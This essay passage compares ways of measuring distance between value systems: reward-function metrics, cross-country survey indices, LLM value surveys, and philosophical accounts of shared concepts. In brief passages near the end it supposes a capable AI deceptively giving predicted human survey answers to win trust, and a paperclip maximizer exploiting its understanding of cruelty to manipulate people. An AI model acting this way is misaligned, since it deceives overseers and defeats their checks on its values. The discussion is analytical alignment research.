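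Skalse and colleagues proved an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, which is the most agent 1 can lose when one plan is replaced with another that agent 2 likes at least as much. As a share of the range between agent 1's best and worst possible results, this loss is at most one constant times the distance and at least another constant times the distance. Worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the distance is small.

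If we allow gambles between futures, we can find the worst cases for H in our table. P gives the human-like civilization a 4 and is equally content with a two-thirds chance of the alien civilization and a one-third chance of the universe of suffering. H values that gamble at only 0.67, so it loses 9.33 points in the swap, or 47% of its 20-point range. C gives the human-like civilization a 1 and would swap it for a 10% chance of a universe of paperclips and a 90% chance of a universe of suffering. H loses 19 points in that swap, or 95% of its range. These are the largest losses H could suffer from any swap that P and C, respectively, would accept.

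So P can be more dangerous to H than you would expect from its distance of 0.26. These are worst cases, however, and P may never be offered that gamble. If P gets its favourite future, H loses only a fifth of its range, compared with half if C gets its favourite. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

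They also proved that STARC is unique up to constant factors, meaning that any pseudometric with both bounds stays between a fixed fraction and a fixed multiple of any STARC distance. They describe this as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between reward functions. It is less complete for our purposes, because constant factors can reverse a close ranking. Suppose one distance can be anywhere from half to twice another. Then two agents at 0.4 and 0.5 by the first measure might be at 0.6 and 0.5 by the second. All such measures give zero for the same pairs, and they rank two distances in the same order when one is many times the other.

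The two teams disagree about whether a distance should depend on the environment. Gleave and colleagues wanted one that would apply in every environment, and they pointed out that no such distance can have a lower bound on regret. In a world that moves to a random state whatever anyone does, regret is always zero, however much the agents' goals differ. STARC has its lower bound because it measures distance within a given environment. This is useful for practical questions because it leaves out disagreements that neither agent could ever act on. But it also means that the distance between two agents can change when their powers do, even if their values stay the same. We know little about the powers of posthumans or very capable AIs, so we don't know which environment to use.

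Skalse and colleagues had two further complaints about EPIC. Its bound compares regret with the size of the numbers in a reward function rather than with how much the agent can gain or lose, and those numbers can be huge even when very little is at stake. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two functions that rank all plans identically in every environment. They also objected that impossible steps still affect DARD. In their example, three states form a ring and every action leads to the next state. The agent's choices make no difference there, yet DARD can give a positive distance to two reward functions that differ only on steps that never happen. A shorter abstract, *A general framework for reward function distances*, also calls both designs ad hoc.

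In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues measured how closely each distance tracked regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one choice of scale and distance lowered EPIC's to 0.052. In a simulated robot arm, where they could only estimate the distances, they got 0.90 for a copy of the true reward function that had only been reshaped, although the correct distance was 0. The copy was still closer than the other functions they tried, and a reversed function was furthest, at 1.71. Estimates of this kind can be more reliable for ranking reward functions than for giving exact distances.

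STARC can also take about as much computing as training an agent, Nyanhongo and colleagues object, because it requires an estimate of how well the agent will do from each state. Researchers originally began comparing reward functions directly in order to avoid that work.

### One scale for two agents

Any distance that stays the same when an agent's scores are rescaled has to put the two agents on a common scale first. The correlation distance does this by dividing each agent's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around their average. One could instead divide by the difference between the best and worst outcomes' scores, and STARC allows either. The choice has a longer history in moral philosophy, where people unsure which moral theory is right want to weigh the theories against one another.

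*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* judges the options by a principle of "equal say", which requires that equally credible theories have equal influence on decisions. It argues that dividing by the range violates this principle. In its example, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst possible results are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives 1% to an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, telling a lie is as bad for the absolutist as ten billion lives of agony are for the utilitarian. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

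Using the variance reduces this effect, because the absolutist's verdicts are all at the extremes and so have a large variance for their range. The article tentatively argues for variance, both for this reason and for more formal ones. It also rejects scaling by the gap between the best and the average outcome, because that would treat a theory and its exact reverse differently. In our table, this gap is 8.5 for H but 11.5 for an agent with H's signs reversed.

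*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, finds that the range, the difference between the best and worst scores, has the best formal properties, though it is crude. Listing the same option twice changes the variance but not the range. The variance can also change when two possible worlds differ only in a detail that is irrelevant under every theory, such as the exact colour of light from a distant star. One commenter replied that using the range makes behaviour depend on extremely remote possibilities.

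Both sides have a point, as we can see by adding a fifth future to P's column, a horror that P scores at −1,000. P's range jumps from 18 to 1,010. Its preference between the two civilizations falls from a third of its range to 0.6%, so P looks almost indifferent between them. With variance, the effect depends on the weight we give the horror. A weight of one in a million raises P's standard deviation only from 6.5 to 6.6.

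Variance, or something like it, seems a better choice than range for measuring the distance between value systems. The main advantage of range is that duplicates don't affect it, but calculating a distance removes most of that advantage because it adds up differences over the same list of outcomes, so the three colours of crystal would still count three times. Variance requires someone to supply the weights. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes using the decision-maker's prior probabilities, held before any evidence. It acknowledges that different people have different priors and that any comparison between them must use one fixed set. A human and a posthuman might expect very different things to happen, so each could calculate a different distance to the other without either making a mistake.

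### Agents without a stable utility function

The discussion so far has assumed that each agent assigns a settled number to every option, but real people often don't. Someone may prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, and no utility function fits those preferences. The correlation distance can't be used in that case because it requires utilities. Counting reversed pairs still works because it requires only a preference between the two options in each pair, not a consistent ranking.

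Preferences also change from day to day. Suppose H gives the scores in the table on Monday, but on Tuesday swaps its scores for the two civilizations, giving 6 to the human-like one and 10 to the alien one. Tuesday's H is closer to the posthuman, P (a distance of 0.07), than to Monday's H (0.19). H's distance from the maximizer, C, hardly changes, going from 0.73 to 0.74. A difference between two agents means little if it is no larger than the ordinary variation within one of them. By that standard, P may not be distinct from H at all, but C clearly is.

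Skalse and Abate found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so studying a person's behaviour may not identify their real utility function. This is a problem for anyone interested in the distant future. If the standard model of a noisy but sensible agent is correct, all the functions that fit are at STARC distance 0 from one another as long as the environment stays the same. But if the environment changes at all in how actions lead to results, the functions that fit the old behaviour can be at distance 1, the maximum. The same happens if the agent begins to discount the future at a slightly different rate.

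The example of the two rooms shows how such a small change can matter so much. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to either room. Its average value is 5 under a reward function that assigns 1,000,000 to the left room and −999,990 to the right, and also under one that assigns 5 to each, so we can't tell from behaviour which function an agent has. If the chance of the left room rises to 50.1%, the action is worth about 2,005 under the first function and still 5 under the second. Nobody has values quite like the first function, but we would have to exclude it by common sense, because behaviour alone doesn't rule it out. Posthumans would live in an environment very different from ours, and nothing we do now fully determines what our values would imply there.

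The model of behaviour may also be wrong. People discount the future unevenly and are sensitive to risk in ways that the standard models leave out. Skalse and Abate show that, if we want the full ordering of plans, the only thing we can safely get wrong in the usual noisy model is how noisy the agent is. They also recount a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that if we try to learn both a person's values and the errors in their reasoning from behaviour alone, some badly wrong answers will always fit.

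We can still use the measure if we consider every column that H might reasonably have and report the smallest and largest distances instead of a single number. For example, we can add the universe of silent crystal, which P scores at 10 and C at 0. Suppose H has never thought about such a universe and might score it anywhere from −10 to 10. Over the five futures, H's distance from P is then between 0.23 and 0.58, and its distance from C is between 0.66 and 0.76. These ranges don't overlap, so P, the posthuman, is closer to H whatever score H would give the crystal universe. When the ranges do overlap, H's present wants don't determine which agent is closer.

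## Distances measured between human populations and AI models

Researchers have also computed distances between real value systems. Nobody has a full utility function for a country or a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), so most of this work relies on survey answers.

### Countries on one scale

In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) measured the cultural distance between pairs of countries. They used answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries to the World Values Survey, which asks about religion, family, work and politics. Their index, which comes from population genetics, treats each question as a place on the genome and each answer as a gene variant.

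For a single question, the index compares how often two random people give different answers when they come from the combined population and when they come from the same country:

index = (disagreement overall − disagreement within countries) / disagreement overall.

Suppose a third of the people in one country say yes to a question, and two thirds do in another country of the same size. Two people picked at random from the combined population disagree half the time, and two from the same country disagree four ninths of the time. The index is the difference between these two rates divided by the first, or 0.11. It is 0 if both countries answer in the same proportions, and 1 if everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no. The cultural distance is the average of this index over all the questions.

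Canada is 0.026 from the United States, Britain 0.046, Japan 0.115, China 0.150 and Egypt 0.234. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that the index isn't linear, so Egypt's figure being nine times Canada's doesn't mean Egypt is nine times as far away. Two countries can also be equally far from a third without being alike. Sweden and Colombia are at similar distances from both the United States and China, but they are 0.261 from each other. Values also differ within a country. The regions of India are on average 0.11 apart, almost as far as Japan is from the United States.

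The index compares whole distributions of answers because averages can hide differences. Brazil and Turkey have almost the same average score on a standard measure of individualism, but opinions vary more in Brazil. The researchers also merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important", because people in some countries choose extreme answers more readily whatever they believe. The results don't seem to depend on the genetic formula. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained programs to identify a respondent's country, and this method reproduced the earlier scales of distance from the United States and China.

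### The same averages, a different pattern

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) uses three measures to compare the answers of four small language models with those of people in six countries. The models were LLaMA 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5, all much weaker than today's best. They were given 143 questions from the same survey in English, German and Czech. Some prompts demanded only a number, and others asked for reasons first.

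The mean squared difference puts every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the squared gaps between the model's answers and a country's average answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how often each answer occurs in the two sets of responses, and is large when the frequencies in one set poorly predict those in the other. Its value can change when the two sets are swapped, so it isn't a metric.

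Libovický's own measure, the self-correlation distance, compares how answers to different questions are related. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions, across respondents for a country and across repeated conversations for a model. The distance is the overall difference between the two tables of correlations.

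Two countries could each have a population that is half religious and in which half the people have traditional views of the family. In one country these are the same people, while in the other, religion and views of the family are unrelated. The first two measures give a distance of zero between the countries, and only the third detects a difference.

| Compared with Americans | Mean squared difference | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Self-correlation distance |
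|---|---|---|---|
| British | 0.009 | 0.07 or 0.15, by direction | 0.79 |
| Czechs | 0.017 | 0.11 or 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Chinese | 0.043 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Iranians | 0.046 | 0.34 or 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, in English, giving reasons | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| LLaMA 3, in English, giving reasons | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |

Mistral's answers differ from Americans' by a mean squared difference of 0.022, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 15% of the answer scale. By this measure, Mistral is within the range of differences between Western countries (0.009 to 0.024), although the British, Germans and Czechs are all closer to Americans than it is. Mistral's pattern of answers is much further from the American pattern, at a distance of 1.62, than any two of the six human populations are from each other (0.64 to 0.95). Its answers were too tightly linked, with an overall correlation strength of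 2.80, against 1.66 for Americans.

Across all models, languages and countries, the mean squared difference had a correlation of 0.47 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence but −0.39 with the self-correlation distance. The correlation between the last two was −0.08. So when a model's averages were closer to people's, its self-correlations tended to be further from theirs. This negative correlation was strongest for Mistral (−0.66), while for EuroLLM and Qwen the correlation was weakly positive. Ranking the models by only one measure could easily give the wrong order for someone who cared about another.

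The results also depend on how the model chooses its words. The figures in the table come from sampling, in which the model's answers vary between conversations, as they do in ordinary use. When Libovický instead made Mistral always choose the most likely next word, its mean squared difference from Americans rose from 0.022 to 0.188, about four times the gap between Americans and Iranians.

A few combinations weaken the pattern result because they fell within the human range. LLaMA 3 answering in German, for example, was 0.89 from the Chinese pattern. The method also treats each conversation with one model as a separate respondent, and we don't know what pattern would emerge from interviewing the same American a hundred times.

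Models can come much closer to the human pattern when they are assigned values. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values, for example, power or tradition, and combined the answers into simulated populations. The relations among values in these populations scored about 0.8 out of 1 for similarity to human ones. This test was more lenient because it compared maps of only ten values and let the researchers rotate and rescale one map to fit the other. The result still suggests that the models have learned how human values fit together, and that this knowledge doesn't fully shape the answers they give when no values are assigned.

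### Models as clouds of answers

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Each of 242 survey questions counted for or against one or more of these values, so a full set of answers gave a point with ten coordinates. They put the questions to every model in 625 imagined situations that varied in factors such as economic pressure and social norms. The answers from one model, or from the people of one country, form a cloud of points.

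They measured the distance between clouds with the Wasserstein distance. If you think of each cloud as a pile of sand, this is roughly how far the grains have to travel when you rearrange one pile into the other as efficiently as possible. For two bell-shaped clouds with a single coordinate,

distance² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in spreads)².

Suppose a country has an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.2, and a model has an average of 0.6 and a spread of 0.1. The squared distance is 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17, so the distance is 0.41, and almost all of it comes from the difference between the averages.

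Real models gave a similar result. The two most distant countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even their nearest country. The shift in averages accounted for about 92% of the squared distance. Models also varied less than people. Of 21 representative models, 11 had a smaller spread than the most uniform country, even though the researchers had put each model in 625 different situations.

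An AI model can be further from the world average than every country without being further from it than every person, even though the gap between countries and models looks like a difference in kind. Zhang and colleagues sorted people into five types, and the rarest type, about a tenth of humanity, was centred 0.691 from the world average. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.608 from that average, while GPT-5 was 0.974 away and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.505. The gap is also easy to fill. One prompt raised Qwen2.5's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85, nearly the distance between the two most distant countries.

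In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gave ten models 3,000 everyday dilemmas and compared the values behind the models' decisions with those of 47 people. The average model and human profiles had a correlation of 0.99. However, correlation ignores a constant added to every score in a profile, while the Wasserstein distance counts it in full. A model that rated every value one point higher than people do would have a correlation of 1 with them but could still lie outside the range of countries.

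That extra point may not reflect a difference in values. Someone who calls everything very important may make the same choices as someone who calls everything fairly important, just as adding 7 to all of H's utilities doesn't change what H does. A habit of giving stronger answers might therefore explain part of the shift that Zhang and colleagues found. Muthukrishna and colleagues had merged answers to try to avoid this problem.

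The wording of the request also affects the measured distance. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 survey questions and measured the gap to people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's gap was 0.341 when they asked the questions plainly in the local language. It fell to 0.313 when they asked the model to answer as a person from the country, and to 0.270 when they asked it to predict what such a person would say. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap was almost the same for the last two requests. Asking a model to predict people's answers tests what it knows about those people, so only the plain question might measure the model's own values.

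### Do models' values converge?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared models with one another using preferences instead of survey answers. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the choice. For each model, they then gave every outcome an average utility and a spread, chosen so that the model would nearly always prefer the outcome with the higher average when the gap between the two averages was large relative to their spreads.

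This gives each model a list of 500 utilities, which can be pictured as an arrow, as with reward functions. Mazeika and colleagues compared the arrows by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge tended to have more similar utilities, which the researchers suspect comes from training on overlapping data. More capable models also had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three random outcomes would form a cycle fell below 1%.

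Models' values can converge without moving closer to human values. Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for a life in another, and found that it valued one Japanese life at about ten American ones. If other models came to share that preference, they would converge on a view most people reject.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models perform whichever task they chose, so the choices had consequences. As in earlier work, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences about which questions to answer, though the trend weakened when the researchers left out models that strongly favoured the first or second option. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for types of question but only 0.5 to 0.6 for kinds of professional work, where a few pairs showed almost no agreement.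 When free to write anything, the models produced similar essays, 84% of them contemplative in tone. With internet access and other tools, they chose more varied activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

Other results count against the claim about consistency. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested preferences with 100 "ladders" of systematically varied statements. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini was coherent 74.3% of the time and the larger GPT-5.4 only 58.6%. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences among countries change with the deployment setting. A model's distance from another model, or from humans, may therefore change with the setting too.

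### From preferences to conduct

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences affect what models do. They first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and said that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in that model's own ranking.

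A panel of AI judges, which didn't know the promised outcome, compared the texts. Those written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Texts written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time, so the models were capable of writing better. The sponsor's purpose did have some effect. Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against texts written for no stated cause, but developers had probably trained the models to avoid those harmful causes.

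Models' preferences seem to predict what they recommend or pick better than how hard they work. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the models also did the tasks they chose. Huang and colleagues, however, found a mismatch between the values that models declared in a questionnaire and the values behind their decisions in dilemmas. For someone deciding which beings to leave the future to, a small distance between stated values is therefore weak evidence of how those beings would act.

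### Beings the questions were not written for

All the survey measures use questions that humans wrote to tell humans apart. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such scales may miss features of values that humans don't have. This may be a modest problem for today's models, since they learned from human writing. It would be much worse for a paperclip maximizer or very strange posthumans, even if they understood the questions as we do.

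On a survey with two questions, about the importance of family and of politics, people might average 0.9 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A paperclip maximizer that answered honestly would give 0 to both, because it values neither for its own sake. Its mean squared difference from people's average answers would be (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. A human hermit who cared about neither family nor politics would get the same score, even if he loved birdsong and hated cruelty. The posthuman P might get a distance of 0 because it values family and politics exactly as we do, even though it would also fill galaxies with silent crystal.

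A capable agent that wanted our trust could get a distance of 0 by predicting the average human answers and giving those instead of its own. Better questions would help only with an honest agent. We could separate the maximizer from the hermit by adding a question about paperclips, but we would first have to know that the maximizer wanted paperclips.

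## Whether both sides share evaluative concepts

On one proposal, two value systems are close when they use the same evaluative concepts, even if they rank outcomes differently. Evaluative concepts, such as fair, cruel and merciful, are concepts people use to judge things good or bad. For example, two judges can disagree about almost every sentence they pass and still agree that sentences should be fair, that some crimes are cruel and that mercy matters.

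The table of four futures allows a crude version of this comparison. Suppose each agent calls a future good if it scores above an empty universe and bad if it scores below. The human H and the strange posthuman P then agree that both civilizations are good, the universe of suffering is bad, and the universe of paperclips is neither. They disagree only about which civilization is better. The paperclip maximizer C agrees with H only about the human-like civilization, and only by coincidence, because C likes it just for its few paperclips.

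Such coincidences are possible because the word "good" contains so little description of what an agent is responding to. Philosophers call concepts like good, right and ought *thin*. *Thick* concepts describe as well as evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives kind, courageous, tactful, selfish and cruel as examples. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, calling someone courageous both praises her and describes her as willing to face risk.

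A ranking of outcomes leaves out thick concepts such as cruelty and cowardice, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues. Suppose two people oppose shelling a town from a safe distance, one because it is cruel and the other because it is cowardly. They will probably disagree about a bloody attack that the general leads in person. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on giving AI human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

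### Berlin's horizon

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, held that human values are many and that they conflict. He denied that this made him a relativist, because he thought all these values lie within a common human horizon. A modern reader who rejects the values of Homeric Greece can still, with enough imagination, see how someone might live by them. If a pursuit falls outside the horizon, we can't understand it as the pursuit of a value.

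Berlin imagined people who worship trees. He could understand them if they thought the trees were divine or symbols of fertility, but he would not know what they meant if they worshipped trees only because trees are wood and had nothing to add when asked why wood matters.

Like the people who worship wood because it is wood, the paperclip maximizer wants paperclips because they are paperclips. We would understand a human collector who told us about rare designs or the satisfaction of completing a set, even if we found the hobby pointless. The maximizer is beyond the horizon by Berlin's test, even though its goal is easy to state, because the test depends on what an agent sees in its goal. A posthuman who filled galaxies with silent crystal would pass if it found the crystal beautiful, but not if it could say only that crystal is crystal.

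It is hard to say where the horizon lies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berlin's account of plural values contains many ambiguities and even obscurities. When asked why pleasure matters, most people soon answer that it just does, and this rarely bothers anyone because other humans give the same answer. A paperclip maximizer could say the same about paperclips. So where we place the horizon may depend partly on which values we are used to accepting without further reasons. A being is also either inside the horizon or outside it, so we can't use the horizon to judge which of two beings inside it is closer.

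### Davidson on interpretation

The American philosopher Donald Davidson made an argument that seems to imply that no value system is too foreign to understand. If you meet a stranger whose language nobody has translated, you can't learn what her sentences mean without knowing what she believes, or learn what she believes without knowing what her sentences mean. Davidson's solution is to assume that she is right about most things. If she says the same word whenever it rains, you suppose that she has noticed the rain and is talking about it.

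Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that, under the principle of charity, an interpreter may attribute some false beliefs and limited contradictions to a speaker, but the speaker's beliefs must be largely true and coherent. According to the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Davidson concluded that we could never have grounds for deciding that other people's concepts or beliefs differ radically from ours.

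Davidson later extended the argument to values, and *Donald Davidson and Moral Realism* (Register, 2006) uses his philosophy to defend the view that there are moral facts. To read a creature's movements as actions, we have to find aims in them that make sense to us. If we find none, we have no grounds for saying it has values. On this view, a wholly alien value system is one we could never have reason to attribute to anyone, rather than one very far from ours.

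The paperclip maximizer easily passes Davidson's test. Suppose we watch it buy steel when the price falls, guard its factories and repair its tools. We can interpret nearly all of this because it shares our beliefs that steel bends, that thieves steal and that a low price is better than a high one. Only its final goal is peculiar. The philosopher Greg Lynch points out that Davidson allowed small-scale differences in concepts, and one strange goal among millions of shared beliefs is small by that standard, however much harm it does. The agreement that interpretation requires can be almost entirely about facts and means. Posthumans with rich, unfamiliar lives might be harder to interpret than the maximizer, so if closeness meant ease of interpretation, the maximizer could count as closer to us than they do.

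### Eklund's other "ought"

Even a community we could interpret perfectly might not share our most basic evaluative concepts. In *Alternative Normative Concepts*, Matti Eklund (2012) imagines people who speak a language much like English. Their words "good", "right" and "ought" guide what they praise and do, just as ours do for us, but apply to different things. Eklund writes the concept their "ought" expresses as ought*.

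Suppose our word "ought" never applies to killing an innocent child for the greater good, while another community's word "ought*" applies to whatever act has the best consequences. They are about to kill a child for this reason, and we protest that they ought not to. They agree, but say that they ought* to. We reply that what they ought* to do is not what they really ought to do. They agree again, and add that what we ought to do is not what one really ought* to do. Everything they say is true, but we may still feel that they have missed something.

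It is hard to say what they have missed. If we say that people ought to follow "ought", they can answer that people ought* to follow ought*. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, borrows the phrase "alarming symmetry" for this. He raises the problem against philosophers who believe that reality itself favours some actions over others, and says his own view may be that there is no further question. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, offer a way to describe the conflict. They argue that people who use different concepts can still disagree about which concept to use. But Eklund's problem returns if we ask which concept they *should* use.

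Such a community may not be possible. If how a word guides action determines what it applies to, then any word that guides action as "ought" does means what "ought" means. Several well-known theories deny that a word's role in guiding action determines what it applies to. One holds that a moral word refers to whatever regulates its use. Eklund recounts the objection that the well-being of kings seems to have regulated sixteenth-century talk of their divine right more than the well-being of people in general did. The theory's defender, Richard Boyd, replied that human well-being regulated moral language even then. Whoever is right about that case, it seems possible for two communities' words to guide action in the same way but apply to different things. Eklund notes that even if it isn't, there could be a more exotic community whose evaluative concepts have no counterparts among ours.

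This makes "sharing a concept" ambiguous for a measure of distance. When the maximizer plans, something settles which action it will take, much as a judgement about what we ought to do settles it for us. The maximizer therefore shares our "ought" if we compare concepts by their role, but it shares almost nothing if we compare them by what they apply to, because its version applies to whatever makes the most paperclips. *Quasi naturalism and the problem of alternative normative concepts* draws a similar line between having the same concept and referring to the same thing. Hanson's critics care about what the concepts apply to, because that determines which future they get.

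### Maps of cases

We can try to measure the overlap with geometry. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors treats a concept as a region in a space where similar things lie close together. For example, a child learns a few typical birds and calls a new animal a bird if it is closer to them than to typical fish. In a 2017 book, the philosopher Martin Peterson applied this to ethics, treating each moral case as a point. Each of five principles (cost and benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness) covers the cases closer to its own typical case than to any other principle's.

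We can draw thick concepts the same way. Suppose we place acts on a line from 0 to 10 by how risky they are, with our typical cowardly, brave and reckless acts at 1, 5 and 9. The boundaries lie halfway between them, at 3 and 7. If another community's typical brave act is at 7 and its other two match ours, its boundaries are at 4 and 8. The two communities use the same word for everything except acts between 3 and 4 and between 7 and 8, so their concepts overlap on 80% of the line. They could still disagree about whether bravery matters more than kindness.

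In *Martin Peterson*, a review of the book, Lokhorst (2018) asks in what respect two cases are supposed to be morally similar, which is Goodman's old objection. Some evidence suggests that people share an answer, at least as a group. When 392 engineering students in Texas compared ten cases, two separate groups produced very similar average maps, and the two cases typical of each principle ended up close together. Individual students agreed much less, with an average correlation between two students' judgements of only 0.29 in one group and 0.23 in the other. A posthuman's map would have to differ from ours by more than these students differed from one another before we could learn much from the difference.

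In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) discuss a related method for comparing AI systems with people, called representational similarity analysis. The method compares how similar each side finds every pair of items. Neither side has to understand the other's words, which makes the method attractive for very strange minds. Rane and colleagues caution that a good match doesn't guarantee that a machine uses human concepts in a human way.

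A match between two maps can badly mislead, because two value systems can group events the same way for different reasons. Humans would group a guard torturing a prisoner with a gang tormenting a dog, because both are cruel, and set apart a worker melting a crate of paperclips as trivial. A paperclip maximizer would produce an identical map, because the first two events don't matter to it and the third is a disaster. Adding a fourth event, in which a nurse comforts a child, makes the maps differ, because the maximizer groups the nurse with the torturers and humans don't. As with comparisons of utilities, the result depends on someone choosing the right cases.

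### When a missing concept looks like a different value

Concepts also affect the earlier measures, because we usually infer what agents want from what they do. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that this person knows what a bike lane is might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

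In another of their examples, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know that the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant. To interpret her behaviour correctly, an observer has to estimate her reward function R together with her picture of how the world works, T̃, from the route ζ that she takes:

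P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃) / P(ζ).

Suppose you think Alice is equally likely to prefer the bakery or the restaurant, and equally likely to know or not know about the building. Of the four combinations, only an Alice who prefers the bakery and knows about the building would go to the bakery. If you see her at the restaurant, three combinations remain, and she prefers the bakery in one of them, so you would give that preference a probability of one third. An observer who assumed she knew about the building would give it a probability of zero.

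Rane and colleagues tested this with simulated travellers in three mazes. Each traveller headed for a pink or a yellow goal, past blue blocks that sometimes had passable notches in a lighter blue. In the hardest case, a traveller preferred pink but didn't realize that the notches were passable, and so reached pink in only one maze. A program that estimated only the traveller's rewards inferred with high confidence that the traveller preferred yellow. A second program, which also accounted for what the traveller had noticed, correctly inferred pink. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% were right about this traveller, and 98% or 99% about each of the other three. People's judgements correlated at 0.97 with the second program's and 0.76 with the first's, although each figure comes from only four cases.

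The paper also gives a limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring such differences. The limit is the largest possible reward, times the mismatch between the two pictures of the world, times γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to later rewards. This last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding can lead to a very large loss for an agent that plans far ahead.

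But the concept Alice lacks is factual, so she and an observer who knows the way could want exactly the same things. The experiment gives us a reason to check an agent's concepts before we measure its values, but it doesn't show that agents with the same concepts have similar values.

### Humans in the service of ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks how much a being loses when its concepts are too poor to describe what it would need. He explores this through seven short fictional memoirs by humans who do what ants want, as the ants conceive of it.

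In the first memoir, people build bridges for ants and spear anteaters, but never study the disease that kills colonies. In the second, people get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the nests. The ants would be appalled if they understood, but they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer then considers restricting how people may help. People who may only give information can report where a predator is but can't explain infection. People who may act only in ways that an ant would recognize can lead infected ants away from the nest but may not develop an antifungal. Colonies still collapse under these restrictions.

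Giving the humans more freedom doesn't settle the matter. In one memoir the Ant Hill is sacred, so humans cover Mars with laboratories to protect ants who must stay on Earth in unaltered hills. In the last memoir, a council tries to determine what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides to send some ants away at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant.

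The bridge builders want what the ants want in every situation that an ant can think about, so a comparison of preferences over those situations would put the two species very close. Everything the ants lose is something they cannot conceive of. The gap in understanding is one-way, since the humans know what a nest is but the ants do not know what an antifungal is. Strange posthumans might likewise have values that include ours and much else that we could not evaluate. Conitzer chose an extreme comparison, and he allows that AI might surpass us by much less, so that we could still follow its reasons with effort.

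### Understanding without caring

A paperclip maximizer trained on human writing could have all our concepts. It might recognize cruelty more reliably than any judge, because knowing what people find cruel makes them easier to manage. It would classify cases as we do, so a measure of shared concepts would put its distance from us near zero even while it prepared to kill us for the metal in our bodies. Humans can also understand a value without caring about it. A good con artist understands trust very well, and a torturer may choose his methods because he knows exactly what is cruel.

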